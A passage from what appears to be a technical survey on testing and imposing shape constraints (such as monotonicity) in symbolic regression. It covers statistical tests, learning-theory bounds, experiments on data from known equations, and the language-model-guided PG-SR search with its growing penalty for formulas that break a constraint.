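The weights Q determine which pairs count. If every pair of binding readings has a weight of 1, b is −3.58, reflecting the overall rise. If only the last pair counts, b is +0.01, or 0.24 standard deviations. The test tries many sets of weights and keeps the largest standardised result, so it can detect both narrow and broad declines. A simulation gives the threshold for that maximum. Chetverikov also leaves out regions where the function is clearly rising, which lowers the threshold and makes real declines elsewhere easier to detect.

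### Failing to reject a rule and establishing it

If a test does not reject monotonicity, the function may be monotonic, or there may be too little data to reveal a decline. *Multiple Testing of a Function's Monotonicity* (Zhao and Kaplan, 2025) therefore also tests the opposite hypothesis, that the function is flat or falling between two given inputs. Rejecting that hypothesis is evidence that the function rises between them.

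The binding readings allow four such comparisons. Setting the false-alarm rate at 1.25% for each comparison keeps the chance of any false claim below 5%, and requires a rise of at least 2.24 standard deviations.

| Step in x | Change | In standard deviations | Rise established? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | +0.53 | 12.5 | yes |
| 1 to 2 | +0.11 | 2.6 | yes |
| 2 to 3 | +0.14 | 3.3 | yes |
| 3 to 4 | −0.01 | −0.2 | no |

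The data are compatible with a curve that never falls, but they establish only that its values at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are in increasing order. The curve could still dip between those points.

Even a large data set may not show whether a constraint holds. Zhao and Kaplan applied their method to the incomes of 29,501 people with between 9 and 16 years of education. They could not reject the hypothesis that average log income rises with education at any of the six steps, although the estimate fell slightly from 10 to 11 years. They could establish a rise at only three steps: from 11 to 12 years, 12 to 13, and 14 to 16.

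Confidence bands are easy to misread. A band is a range around the estimated curve that contains the whole true curve with a stated probability. Zhao and Kaplan point out that a wide band can contain a rising curve even if the estimate falls everywhere, so finding one is only weak evidence that the true curve rises.

Their method can use the bootstrap to set a single threshold for all the steps:

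1. Draw a new data set of the same size from the original one, with replacement.
2. Estimate each step again and divide its deviation from the original estimate by its standard error.
3. Record the largest result.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the value that only 5% of the results exceed.

The standard bootstrap works for ordinary averages but not for isotonic regression. Cattaneo, Jansson and Nagasawa (2023) explain in *Bootstrap-Assisted Inference for Generalized Grenander-type Estimators* that it gives the wrong distribution for such estimates even in large samples. Their correction keeps the random variation from the resampling but estimates the local shape of the curve separately.

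*Contraction and uniform convergence of isotonic regression* (Yang and Barber, 2017) gives a confidence band that needs no bootstrap and is valid for small samples. For the five readings, with 95% confidence and a noise standard deviation of 0.03, the band runs from 0.67 to 0.85 at x = 3 and from 0.70 to 0.88 at x = 4. The true values, 0.75 and 0.80, lie inside it. But the band assumes that the true function never decreases, so it can't be evidence for that assumption.

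Sen (2025), in *Kernel-Based Nonparametric Tests for Shape Constraints*, notes that imposing a constraint on a model can make an estimate more precise but prevents the analyst from finding out whether the data support the constraint. Sen therefore fits the curve without the constraint and then tests its slope at points chosen in advance. In stock-market data, many apparent violations of monotonicity were not statistically significant.

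### Choosing the tolerance

Yang and Barber call a sequence ε-monotone if no value exceeds a later one by more than ε. A checker can use the same definition, but the right ε depends on why the rule needs to allow decreases.

An analyst should be cautious about adopting a rule from noisy readings, but should apply the rule strictly to a formula, because a formula's output contains no measurement noise. For the binding data, the quartic falls by only 0.06 between its peak and x = 4. Over the measured range, it would pass a test with ε set to 0.085, twice the standard deviation of a difference between readings, but it fails with ε set to 0.001.

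A larger tolerance makes sense if the true quantity may dip a little, and it is necessary if the rule contains a number that the analyst estimated from the data. Xiao and colleagues write that the equilibrium in their reaction-rate task is identifiable from the recorded concentrations. Suppose noise led to an estimate of 1.15 instead of 1.173. The true rate at 1.15 is about 0.012, so a checker that required the rate there to be within 0.001 of zero would reject the true law. The tolerance should therefore be at least the slope at the equilibrium, 0.523, multiplied by the likely error in the equilibrium estimate.

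### Stress in aluminium

Xiao and colleagues use statistical constraints for one task with real measurements, stretching tests of the aluminium alloy 6061-T651 at 20 to 300 °C. Because the measurements are noisy, they derive the constraints from trends in the data and engineering knowledge of the alloy, rather than imposing them pointwise. One constraint is that stress rises with strain (the stretch as a share of the original length). It covers the elastic regime, in which the metal springs back after unloading, and the early plastic regime, in which it stays deformed. Their description also includes near-zero stress at small strain and softening at higher temperatures. A further rule, that the metal can still carry a load at large deformation, appears in the description but is missing from their summary table.

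The paper gives no number for "small", "near-zero" or "early", and does not specify a trend test, bin width or significance level. It also leaves unclear whether the statistical check applies only to the data when the experts choose the constraints, or also to each candidate's output. For a later experiment with added noise, the paper again describes the checking only as statistical.

These choices can decide whether a correct formula passes. Aluminium has a stiffness of about 69 gigapascals, so a strain of only 0.1% produces a stress of about 69 megapascals, roughly a quarter of the stress at which this alloy starts to deform permanently at room temperature. A checker that treated 0.1% as a small strain and required a stress below 10 megapascals would reject the correct elastic law. If it used a strain of 0.01% instead, the stress would be about 7 megapascals and the law would pass.

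The growth rule needs an upper limit on strain because stress eventually falls as the metal approaches failure. Xiao and colleagues note that the elastic, plastic and failure regions vary considerably with temperature. A single limit for all temperatures could therefore lie before the stress peak in one test and after it in another.

One possible version of the constraints, with illustrative numbers, is:

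```
small strain   stress between -10 and 10 MPa at strains up to 0.01%
growth         at each temperature, mean stress rises from bin to bin
               up to 80% of the strain at which measured stress peaks
softening      mean stress at strains of 1% to 2% is lower at 300 °C
               than at 20 °C
```

The growth rule compares only bins at the same temperature. If hot samples stretch further before breaking, most readings at large strain come from hot, soft metal. Stress averaged over all temperatures could then fall with strain even if it rises in every test.

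Sen found that such background conditions matter in data on US Treasury bills. Theory predicts that the extra return on a bill rises with its maturity. Tests that ignored interest rates gave evidence against this only at the longest maturities. When Sen allowed the returns to depend on the prevailing short-term rate, the tests also rejected a steady rise at maturities of five to eight months.

### An oscillator that breaks two sensible rules

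The first oscillator in PG-SR shows that a pointwise rule can fail even without noise. Its damping terms, −0.5v³ − 0.5xv, sometimes speed the motion up, as an earlier example showed. Multiplying them by v gives the rate at which they add energy and shows how often this happens:

−0.5v²(v² + x)

This is positive whenever x is below −v². In small swings, v² is much smaller than the largest displacement, so x is below −v² for most of the time the oscillator spends on the negative side. A rule requiring damping at every point would fail at nearly half of the readings.

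Comparing the heights of successive peaks avoids this problem, but the decline becomes hard to measure as the swings get smaller. A swing of 0.6 shrinks by about a fifth per cycle, while a swing of 0.2 shrinks by only 2%, or 0.004. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would hide that decline between two successive peaks. A candidate formula has no noise, so a program can simulate it and check whether each peak is lower than the last.

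Another prior, that a restoring force pulls the oscillator back towards equilibrium, fails in a different place. With the oscillator at rest, the acceleration is

0.8 sin(x) − 0.2x³ − x cos(x)

This should be negative for positive x. It is negative up to about x = 1.39, but positive from there to x = 1.90, with a maximum of about 0.03. An oscillator released from rest at x = 1.6 would move away from zero and eventually settle near 1.9. A checker that tested the restoring force from x = 0 to x = 2 would reject the true law unless its tolerance exceeded 0.03, which is a third of the strongest restoring force at smaller displacements.

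The data could not have revealed this, because the recorded motion never reaches the region where the rule fails. It starts at x = 0.5 with a velocity of 0.5 and turns back at about x = 1.1. The training data cover an even smaller range, because Xiao and colleagues reserve the first 20 units of time for testing extrapolation, and after that the swings stay within about 0.65 of the equilibrium. Within that distance the force does push back toward the equilibrium, so an analyst would have good reason to adopt the rule there but would be wrong to apply it up to x = 2.

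A constraint derived from data should therefore extend beyond the measured range only if there is a theoretical reason. Chemistry provides such a reason for the binding curve. The rule that springs pull back is not true of this oscillator, although it sounds equally general.

### Constraints and fit from the same data

PG-SR uses the training data twice, first to check the suggested priors and then to fit the formulas. A formula's agreement with a constraint checked this way is weaker evidence than it seems, because a formula that fits the data closely will usually reproduce the pattern that led to the constraint.

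The binding readings, for example, establish that the output is higher at each step up to x = 3, so an analyst might require a candidate to rise from 0 to 3. The quartic passes because it rises from x = 0 to about x = 3.55. To reject it, the analyst needs the rule for higher concentrations, which comes from chemistry.

A constraint derived from the same data can still help a search. It summarises many readings, so it can steer the search away from formulas that fit the errors in individual readings. But unlike a principle from outside the data, it can't supply information that the data lack.

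An analyst who chooses constraints after looking at the data is also more likely to mistake noise for a real pattern. If the analyst runs 20 independent tests for patterns that do not exist, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance of finding at least one is 64%. Xiao and colleagues list the priors that their experts kept but not how many the experts considered, so it is difficult to judge how much this affected the selection. Zhao and Kaplan's threshold accounts for all the steps they test, but only if the analyst fixes the list beforehand.

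The cleanest solution is to derive the constraints from one experiment and fit the formula to another. An analyst with only one data set can split it and use one part for each purpose, but both parts will share any systematic error, such as that from a badly calibrated sensor. Splitting also leaves fewer readings for the tests, which already miss many real declines in small samples.

### Reading physical properties from data automatically

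Some recent methods infer more than the shape of a curve. In *What Should a Large Language Model See?* (2026), Yang and Thomson measure physical properties of a changing field, such as the concentration of a chemical across a surface, and give them to a language model that proposes an equation. They split the field into waves of different lengths and follow each wave over time:

- If the waves grow or decay steadily, the equation probably contains only a first derivative in time. If they oscillate, it contains a second derivative.
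- In a linear system with diffusion, the decay rate of a wave is a straight-line function of its squared wavenumber (the number of waves per unit length, up to a constant factor). A poor straight-line fit suggests that the equation is nonlinear.
- If the field at a later time matches the earlier field much better after a shift, something is probably carrying the pattern along.

These clues are not conclusive. For example, a strongly damped system with a second derivative can decay as steadily as one with only a first derivative.

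The language model found exactly the correct terms for 14 of 44 simulated fields when it received the measurements, compared with 2 of 43 when it received slices of the raw data. When Yang and Thomson gave it measurements from the wrong field, it followed them as readily as correct ones. Its average score for finding the right terms, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.72 to 0.24, below the 0.39 that using the same list of terms for every field would have achieved.

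All 44 fields were noise-free, and Yang and Thomson call their measurements fragile to noise. For example, noise worsens the straight-line fit, so a noisy linear system could look nonlinear. A program that then made nonlinearity a hard constraint would reject the true equation.

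## What learning theory says a constraint achieves

A search that tries many formulas will find some that match the readings by luck. If 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right by luck alone. With fewer guessers, a perfect score becomes less likely. Statistical learning theory applies the same reasoning to models. A constraint removes candidate models, so the training error of the best remaining one is a better guide to its expected error on new data.

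### Counting the models that remain

A Boolean function takes inputs that are each on or off and gives an output that is on or off. Four inputs have 16 combinations, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 Boolean functions of four inputs. Only 168 of them are monotone, meaning that switching an input on never switches the output off.

Suppose a program picks one function after seeing n independent examples, and the error is the share of outputs that the function gets wrong. For a single function fixed in advance, the chance that its expected error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Multiplying by the number of functions, |H|, limits the chance that this happens to any of them. Setting that limit to δ and solving for t gives the largest gap to expect:

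t = √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With 100 examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the gap is 0.27 for all 65,536 functions and 0.20 for the 168 monotone ones. Without the constraint, it would take about 174 examples to reach 0.20. The constraint removes 99.7% of the functions, but the gain is modest because the gap depends only on the logarithm of their number.

The analyst must also choose the constraint before seeing the examples. If the analyst uses the data to decide whether the output should rise or fall with each input, there are 16 possible rules and up to 16 × 168 = 2,688 functions to consider, and the gap is 0.23. This affects PG-SR, whose experts consult patterns in the training data when they select priors.

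Yaser Abu-Mostafa studied such side information under the name "hints", beginning with *Learning from hints in neural networks* (1990). *A Method for Learning from Hints* (Abu-Mostafa, 1992) gives each hint to the training program as a set of examples, which the program treats the same way as the data. *Hints and the VC Dimension* (Abu-Mostafa, 1993) measures how a hint changes the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. For the Boolean functions of four switches, monotonicity lowers it from 16 to 6. The six inputs with exactly two switches on can still have any combination of labels, because none of them can be reached from another only by turning switches on.

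Abu-Mostafa also defined a VC dimension for the hint itself, to estimate how many examples a learner needs to "absorb" it. Deciding how many sample points a modern checker needs to test a constraint is much the same problem. In *Monotonicity Hints*, Sill and Abu-Mostafa (1996) reported significant improvements from such hints in credit card applications and medical diagnosis.

### Rademacher complexity and PG-SR's proposition

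Counting does not work for formulas with adjustable constants, because there are infinitely many. Rademacher complexity instead measures how well a class of functions can match pure noise:

ℛₙ(H) = average over random signs of [ max over f in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A flexible class contains a function that is large wherever the sign is positive and small wherever it is negative, so the class has high complexity.

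On the five inputs of the binding example, a function free to take any values between 0 and 1 best matches a pattern of signs by being 1 at each plus and 0 at each minus. The class of all such functions therefore has a complexity of 0.5. A function that must never fall can at best step from 0 to 1 once, and averaging over all 32 patterns gives the monotonic class a complexity of 0.275. With 100 inputs, the complexity of the unconstrained class is still 0.5 but that of the monotonic class is only 0.075, so more data help only if something restricts the class.

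Xiao and colleagues use a standard bound, which holds for every f in H with probability at least 1 − δ:

R(f) ≤ R̂ₙ(f) + 2λℛₙ(H) + M√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

R is the expected error, R̂ₙ is the training error, λ limits how fast the error changes with the prediction, and M is the largest possible error. For squared error with all values between 0 and 1, λ is 2 and M is 1. With 100 readings and 95% confidence, the bound on the gap between R and R̂ₙ is 2.12 for the unconstrained class and 0.42 for the monotonic one. The first bound is useless because the error can't exceed 1, and the second is not much better because always guessing 0.5 gives a squared error of at most 0.25.

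Their proposition is that the formulas satisfying the constraints, H_C, are no more complex than the full class: ℛₙ(H_C) ≤ ℛₙ(H). The proof takes two steps:

1. H_C is part of H, so for any pattern of signs, the best match in H_C can't beat the best match in H.
2. Averaging over all patterns preserves this inequality.

### How far the guarantee goes

Xiao and colleagues describe this result as a guarantee against pseudo-equations, but it doesn't support a claim that strong. One reason is that a constraint can leave the complexity unchanged. For example, requiring the binding output to rise between x = 5 and x = 10 rules out the quartic, but among all functions with values between 0 and 1, the complexity at the five measured inputs stays at exactly 0.5. The same requirement could lower the complexity in a narrower class, such as polynomials.

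Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the inequality is not strict, but they expect a real reduction in practice because formulas that violate the constraint can "flip signs" to match noise. However, this requires a varied set of formulas rather than a single formula with fixed constants, and a constraint may remove formulas that add nothing to the variety.

The proposition also assumes that the true law satisfies the constraints, but the proof never uses this. By symmetry, the false rule "more substance never fills sites" also lowers the complexity to 0.275. The best curve that obeys this rule is a flat line through the mean of the readings. Its training error is a fairly reliable guide to its expected error, but both are large. The assumption matters because it ensures that H_C contains at least one good model.

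Expected error is an average over the conditions that produced the training data, so the bound does not cover extrapolation. The bound also requires independent readings, but successive readings of an oscillator depend on each other. *Physics-informed learning under mixing* (Scampicchio, 2025) shows that the error can still fall at the usual rate with dependent data, after an initial period, though this result does not cover extrapolation either.

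Finally, a model can have a small expected error and still violate a scientific principle, as the curve x/(1 + x) + 0.01 showed. In *Fast Learning Rates for Physics-Informed Kernel Methods*, Brogat-Motte, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example, the function ε sin(x/ε²), whose values shrink to zero as ε does while its slopes grow without limit. Adding this function to the true binding curve with ε = 0.01 changes no value by more than 0.01, so the expected error is tiny. But the slope then swings between about −100 and 100, so the curve violates monotonicity thousands of times over the measured range.

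A curve can also meet every constraint and fit the readings, yet predict new data badly. The plateau curve follows the binding readings closely and never falls. If it is changed to stay at 0 until x = 0.99 and then rise steeply to 0.53 at x = 1, it still meets all four conditions of the binding example, and its NMSE on the readings is still 0.0001. But on new noise-free data spread evenly from 0 to 4, its NMSE is about 0.74, which makes it close to a pseudo-equation by Xiao and colleagues' formal definition.

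### How quickly the error falls

The late jump is possible only because there is no reading between 0 and 1. With a reading every 0.1, a fitted curve that never falls can't stray nearly as far from the true one. *Nonparametric Shape-restricted Regression* (Guntuboyina and Sen, 2017) reviews results on how quickly the error must shrink as readings are added. The error here is the mean squared distance between the fitted and true values at the measured inputs.

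| Assumption about the curve | Error falls like | Ten times the data divides the error by |
|---|---|---|
| none, so the best fit is the readings themselves | does not fall | 1 |
| never falls | n^(−2/3) | 4.6 |
| convex (or concave) | n^(−4/5) | 6.3 |
| correct formula with a few unknown constants | n^(−1) | 10 |

The binding curve both rises and bends downwards, so the concavity constraint gives the faster of the two shape-constrained rates. Symbolic regression is appealing largely because a correct formula is a stronger constraint than any general shape (last row), but the search has to find that formula first.

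For isotonic regression, the bound is

error ≤ C(σ²V/n)^(2/3) + Cσ² ln(en)/n

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, V is the total rise of the true curve and C is a constant. No method can do substantially better for every rising curve, and isotonic regression achieves this without any setting for the analyst to tune.

Isotonic regression also has a smaller error bound when the true curve is simple. If the curve consists of k flat steps and the n readings have Gaussian noise with variance σ², the error is at most σ²(k/n) ln(en/k). An analyst who knew where the steps were could average the readings on each one and get an error of σ²k/n. Isotonic regression works without that knowledge, and with 1,000 readings and two steps its error is at most 7.2 times as large.

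These results become much weaker with more inputs. *Isotonic regression in general dimensions* (2017) finds that with d inputs and n data points, the error falls only as about (k/n)^(2/d), even when the true function consists of k constant blocks. With four inputs, as in the *E. coli* task, ten times as much data cuts the error to about a third.

### Constraints that are equations

An equation can reduce the number of unknowns a model has to learn from data. Marcondes (2025), in *Complexity Dependent Error Rates for Physics-informed Statistical Learning via the Small-ball Method*, considers models with q adjustable coefficients and a linear equation whose solutions have only k. With n data points, the bound on the squared error is then proportional to k/n instead of q/n. For a quartic, the condition f(0) = 0 reduces five coefficients to four, which lowers the bound by a fifth. Newton's law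 of cooling with a known rate and room temperature leaves only the starting temperature unknown, so for a model with ten coefficients it would lower the bound by nine tenths. Penalizing violations of the equation gives the same bound as enforcing it exactly, if the penalty's weight is above a certain threshold and the equation is exactly true.

*Understanding Generalization in Physics Informed Models through Affine Variety Dimensions* (2025) takes a similar approach, in which the size of the set of coefficients that satisfy the equation determines how well the model generalises.

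Inequality constraints such as monotonicity usually leave the number of coefficients unchanged. The true binding curve has a slope of at least 0.04 up to x = 4. Once there are enough data to estimate the slope with an error below 0.04, a good fit from a suitable family of formulas will rise over this range even without the constraint. The constraint therefore helps mainly when data are scarce or when the model is used outside the measured range.

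For laws with several variables, an exact equation can reduce the dimension of the learning problem by one. Doumèche (2026), in *Minimax Rates for imperfect Physics-Informed Regression*, proves this for several common types of differential equation. For steady heat flow across a plate, where the temperature has three derivatives, the squared error after n observations falls like n^(−0.75) without the equation and n^(−0.86) with it. The faster rate is the same as for a function of one variable, because only the temperatures along the edge remain to be learned.

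Brogat-Motte and colleagues study the case where a laboratory has to measure the derivatives too. With n ordinary readings and enough measurements of the slope in every direction, the typical error (the square root of the squared error) falls like n^(−1/2), compared with n^(−1/4) in the worst case without the slope measurements. Reaching the faster rate takes at least on the order of n² slope measurements, or roughly 10,000 for 100 ordinary readings.

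### When the prior is false

Suppose an instrument fault, or some real effect, makes the true output drop by 0.1 halfway through a series of readings and otherwise stay constant. An analyst who requires the fitted curve never to fall gets a flat line halfway between the two levels. Even with unlimited data, this line misses every true value by 0.05, a squared error of 0.0025. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03, the raw readings have an average squared error of 0.0009. The example is based on *Estimating Piecewise Monotone Signals* (Minami, 2019), which proves that isotonic regression is always worse than no smoothing at all when the monotonicity constraint is sufficiently false.

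If the drop were only 0.02, the permanent error would be 0.0001, and with enough readings the false constraint would still give a smaller error than the raw data. Guntuboyina and Sen give a general bound of this kind. The error is at most the squared distance from the truth to a monotonic curve, which more readings don't reduce, plus a term that shrinks as readings are added.

A false constraint can even make a fit look trustworthy. *Global risk bounds and adaptation in univariate convex regression* (2013) shows that if the true curve is not convex, the convex fit approaches the closest convex curve. If the true curve bends downwards everywhere, the closest convex curve is a straight line, and the fit approaches it at nearly the fast rate of 1/n. An analyst who wrongly required the binding curve to be convex from 0 to 4 would thus quickly settle on a line with an NMSE of 0.16, and would get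 almost the same line each time they repeated the experiment.

A soft constraint can avoid this permanent error if its weight fades relative to the data. Minami studies "nearly-isotonic" regression, which minimises

½ Σ(yᵢ − θᵢ)² + λ Σ max(θᵢ − θᵢ₊₁, 0)

Here θᵢ are the fitted values, and the second sum adds up all the declines. For a drop of size D halfway through n readings, ignoring noise, the best fit lowers the first level by 2λ/n and raises the second by the same amount, so the fitted drop is D − 4λ/n. If λ grows in proportion to n, the fitted drop is too small by the same amount however large n is. Minami's theory suggests a λ of order σ√(n ln n), which grows more slowly than n. With λ equal to σ√(n ln n), the fit reduces the drop of 0.1 to 0.074 with 100 readings but only to 0.096 with 10,000.

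In *Physics-informed machine learning as a kernel method*, Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2024) find the same behaviour when they penalise violations of a differential equation. In their simplest example, the prior is that the curve is constant. If this is true, the squared error falls as 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. If it is false and the penalty's weight shrinks as n^(−2/3), the error still falls at the same rate as the weight, which is the best possible rate for such curves without the prior. In simulations with up to 10,000 readings, the fitted exponents for the error were −1.02 when the true curve was constant and −0.77 when it was 1 + 0.1|x|.

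The benefit of an almost correct equation also usually fades. Doumèche shows that the equation can't improve the rate if its error is above a threshold, and that this threshold generally falls as readings accumulate. In the heat-flow example the threshold falls like n^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many readings. An imperfect law may therefore be useful for a long time, but with enough data the readings provide more information than the law. The analyst doesn't need to know the size of the law's error, because testing several penalty weights on held-out data gives nearly the best result.

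The penalty in PG-SR's soft constraint grows as the search proceeds, and its final strength does not depend on the number of readings. These results therefore do not guarantee that more data would correct a false prior in PG-SR. In one experiment, however, Xiao and colleagues found that wrong priors did about as well as none.

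## Experiments on data from a known equation

Learning theory provides little information about extrapolation, but researchers can measure it directly by generating the data themselves. They choose a law, calculate its outputs, often add noise, and give the search program only the resulting numbers. Because they know the law, they can calculate a candidate's true error at any input without taking a measurement. They can also check structural recovery, meaning whether the search found the law's terms or a different formula with similar values.

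Testing on data from a known equation tends to favour constraints, because a researcher who knows the equation can make sure that the constraints are true. Kronberger and colleagues, for example, derived theirs by analysing each formula and its derivatives. A scientist studying an unknown system cannot be as sure that the constraints are true.

### Two resistors in parallel

The resistor experiment by Kubalík and colleagues used a problem that Błądek and Krawiec had introduced. The ten training points had noise in both resistances and in the output, and the standard deviation of the noise in each variable was a tenth of that variable's standard deviation. The constraints included the symmetry and the upper limit that hold for any two resistors in parallel, and also required two equal resistors in parallel to have half the resistance of one.

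A formula counted as acceptable if it differed from the true law by at most a tenth of the output's standard deviation at all 40,000 points of a fine grid.

| Search | Runs with an acceptable formula |
|---|---|
| Training error only | 0 of 50 |
| Constraints, with coefficients fitted to the data | 8 of 50 |
| Constraints, with coefficients fitted to data and constraints | 16 of 50 |

Each formula was a weighted sum of terms. The second version set the weights by least squares using only the data, which could make the violations worse. The third version changed the weights at random and kept a change only if it improved the fit or reduced the violations without making the other worse.

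Of the 16 acceptable formulas in the third version, 14 had a lower training error than the true law, and none was the law itself. Those 14 had fitted some of the noise but stayed fairly close to the law everywhere on the grid.

Kubalík and colleagues report that constraints reduced the error relative to the true law by six orders of magnitude. This figure overstates the benefit because it compares the median of all 50 unconstrained runs with the median of only the successful constrained runs. The success counts are a better measure, but they also favour the constrained searches. Each constrained run produced a set of formulas, and the researchers used the true law to find an acceptable one, which a scientist who did not know the law could not do.

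### Constraints that did not lower the error

Kronberger and colleagues tested 19 formulas, most of them from physics textbooks. For each one they generated 100 training points and 100 test points, once without noise and once with noise of 5% of the output's standard deviation. They ran each search 30 times. Searches with constraints nearly always produced formulas with the required shape, but no algorithm did so in every run without them.

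However, the constraints usually made the test error worse. The 42 comparisons included four sets of real-world data. Ordinary genetic programming, the evolutionary search for formulas, had a lower median error without constraints in 27 of the comparisons, and a version that also fine-tunes the constants in each formula did in 32. On noise-free data from the law of black-body radiation, constraints raised that version's median NMSE from 0.023 to 0.177.

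The law satisfied these constraints, so they did not exclude it. The problem must have come from the search or the checker. Interval arithmetic can reject valid formulas, and discarding many formulas may leave the remaining ones too similar for the evolutionary search to make progress. Kronberger and colleagues could not determine which effect mattered more.

The results for polynomials support this explanation. A solver can directly find the best-fitting polynomial among those that can be proved, using sums of squares, to have the required shape. This avoids both the evolutionary search and interval arithmetic. The constrained polynomial's NMSE on the radiation law was 0.016, lower than that of the fine-tuning search with or without constraints. But such polynomials can have more than a thousand terms, which defeats the purpose of looking for a readable formula.

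Haider and colleagues repeated the comparison with more noise and added two programs that treat each constraint as a separate goal instead of discarding candidates that violate it. They tested 13 functions within the training range. For extrapolation, they added three more functions and reserved the outer part of each input range for testing. The table counts the functions for which constraints gave a better, equal or worse result. Noise is the variance of the errors as a share of the output's variance.

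| Noise | Within the range: better / equal / worse | Outside the range: better / equal / worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 / 6 / 5 | 0 / 4 / 12 |
| 10% | 12 / 0 / 1 | 7 / 0 / 9 |
| 30% | 9 / 0 / 4 | 5 / 1 / 10 |
| 100% | 10 / 0 / 3 | 10 / 0 / 6 |

Constraints appear to help with noisy data inside the range, but the counts compare the best of five constrained methods with the best of three unconstrained ones. Comparing ordinary genetic programming with and without constraints is fairer. In that comparison, constraints lowered the median error for 7 of the 13 formulas at 10% noise and 6 at 100%, about what chance would give. Haider and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the best constrained and unconstrained methods.

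Enforcing the constraints did reliably produce formulas with the required shape. Ordinary genetic programming broke at least one constraint in 68% of runs without noise and 94% of runs with the most noise. When the program discarded formulas that broke a constraint, none of its final formulas broke one at any of 100,000 test inputs.

Polynomials benefited more clearly outside the training range. At 10% noise, constraints lowered their extrapolation error for 12 of the 16 functions and raised it for three, and the counts were the same at 30%. High-degree polynomials tend to take extreme values outside the data, so they have the most room for improvement. On the function 1/(1 + x⁻⁴) + 1/(1 + y⁻⁴) at 10% noise, constraints reduced the polynomial's extrapolation NMSE from about 3,900 to 0.63.

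The effect of constraints on formula search depended heavily on the function. On the same function at 30% noise, constraints reduced the extrapolation NMSE of ordinary genetic programming from 3.8 to 0.09. But on a hill-shaped function of two inputs at 10% noise, all four constrained searches had a median NMSE of 2.65, compared with 0.15 for the best unconstrained search.

Four different programs are unlikely to have the same error unless they returned the same formula, probably a constant. A constant satisfies the constraints, which forbade the output from falling before the first input reached 1 and from rising after that. The constraints had no tolerance, so a nearly perfect fit that peaked at 1.001 would have broken them. The constrained polynomial, whose solver can place a peak exactly, had an NMSE of 0.14. A small tolerance on the position of the peak might have avoided the problem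 for the other programs.

In a later study, Haider compared one of these multi-goal programs with an extended version on points outside the training range and found no significant difference. The study did not include an unconstrained search, so it can't show whether the constraints helped.

### Some constraints help a search more than others

In *Active Learning in Symbolic Regression with Physical Constraints*, Medina, Gangan and colleagues (2023) measured how often PySR rediscovered Newton's law of gravity, Gm₁m₂/r², from ten random points. They limited the search to 20 iterations because PySR would always find this law if it ran long enough. They then tried four soft constraints, one at a time.

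Requiring the force to become infinite at zero distance, the only constraint that helped, raised the rediscovery rate by about 10%. Requiring the correct limit at large distances, monotonicity or a positive force lowered it, although gravity satisfies all three.

Medina and colleagues suggest that the search can satisfy the first constraint with the simple term 1/r, which is also a building block of the law. The other three may need more complicated structures, or many wrong formulas may satisfy them. A positive force, for instance, could depend on distance in almost any way. A true constraint can therefore lead the search to formulas that satisfy it easily but are no closer to the law.

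They also tested a symmetry constraint on a longer formula, for the distance between two points in polar coordinates. Without noise, the search needed 139 data points on average with the constraint and 213 without it. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.061), and it was smaller with a little noise. At the highest noise level, the search didn't find the formula with or without the constraint.

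Medina and colleagues applied their constraints only at the start of the search, to steer it in the right direction, and then removed them. PG-SR instead uses a penalty that starts weak and grows as the search proceeds.

### How PG-SR searches

By the time the search begins, a language model and human experts have already turned the priors into a checker. The search itself has three stages, although the third runs at intervals during the second:

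1. **Warm-up.** The language model receives a statistical summary of the data and proposes 100 formulas with blank constants. A standard optimiser fills in the constants. The program keeps all the formulas, including violators, but asks for repairs if none of them passes the checker. It then divides them among ten separate groups, called islands, to preserve variety.
2. **Evolution.** The program picks an island and shows the language model two of its formulas, together with notes on what has worked before. The model proposes four new ones. If a fitted formula fails the checker, the program tries up to ten new starting points for its constants, because the same structure may pass with other values.
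3. **Refinement.** After every 100 candidates, the program analyses where the best formula on each island makes its largest errors. The language model uses this analysis to propose improvements, and the program records what worked and what failed.

Xiao and colleagues allow 10,000 candidates in each search. With GPT-4o-mini as the language model, a run takes about 10 hours and costs $4.70.

### A penalty that grows during the search

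PG-SR first converts each formula's error into a fit score s, which is 0 for the worst formula on its island and 1 for the best. With the published settings, a formula that passes the checker scores

0.4 + 1.2s

so valid formulas always score between 0.4 and 1.6. For a violator, the score also depends on t, the share of the 10,000 candidates already used:

(1 − φ)(0.4 + 1.2s) − 1.2φ, where φ = (60ᵗ − 1)/59

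The value of φ rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, slowly at first and then steeply. As φ rises, the differences between violators shrink and all their scores fall. Halfway through, 60ᵗ is 7.75 and φ is 0.114, so the best-fitting violator scores 0.886 × 1.6 − 0.137 = 1.28.

| Share of budget used | φ | Best violator | Worst violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 0.03 | 1.52 | 0.35 |
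| 50% | 0.11 | 1.28 | 0.22 |
| 75% | 0.35 | 0.62 | −0.16 |
| 80% | 0.43 | 0.39 | −0.29 |
| 100% | 1 | −1.20 | −1.20 |

A formula that breaks a constraint and has s = 1 scores 1.6 − 2.8φ. This falls to 0.4, the lowest score for a valid formula, when φ is 3/7 and t is 0.798. Formulas that break a constraint therefore all rank below every valid formula only in about the last 2,000 of the 10,000 candidates. Before then, the search can still use them to reach better formulas.

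The penalty starts to matter earlier than the ranking suggests. When PG-SR chooses formulas to show the language model, it picks each with probability proportional to exp(score/0.1) at the initial setting. Halfway through the budget, a valid formula with a score of 1.6 is therefore about 25 times as likely to be picked as an invalid one with a score of 1.28. A quarter of the way through, it is only about 2.3 times as likely.

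The strength of the penalty also depends on the worst formula on the island, which can make the search much stricter early on than the schedule's gentle start suggests. Suppose an island holds a violator with a squared error of 0.001, a valid formula with an error of 0.01, and a third formula with an error of 100. The third formula stretches the scale so much that the other two both have fit scores close to 1. After only 1% of the budget, the valid formula ranks above the violator, although its error is ten times as large.

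### Results on five tasks

Xiao and colleagues compared PG-SR with 13 other methods. Six search for formulas without a language model, four use networks pretrained on many artificial formulas, and three use a language model during the search. The table gives the extrapolation NMSE for PG-SR and four of the strongest competitors. All the methods shown except PySR use GPT-4o-mini.

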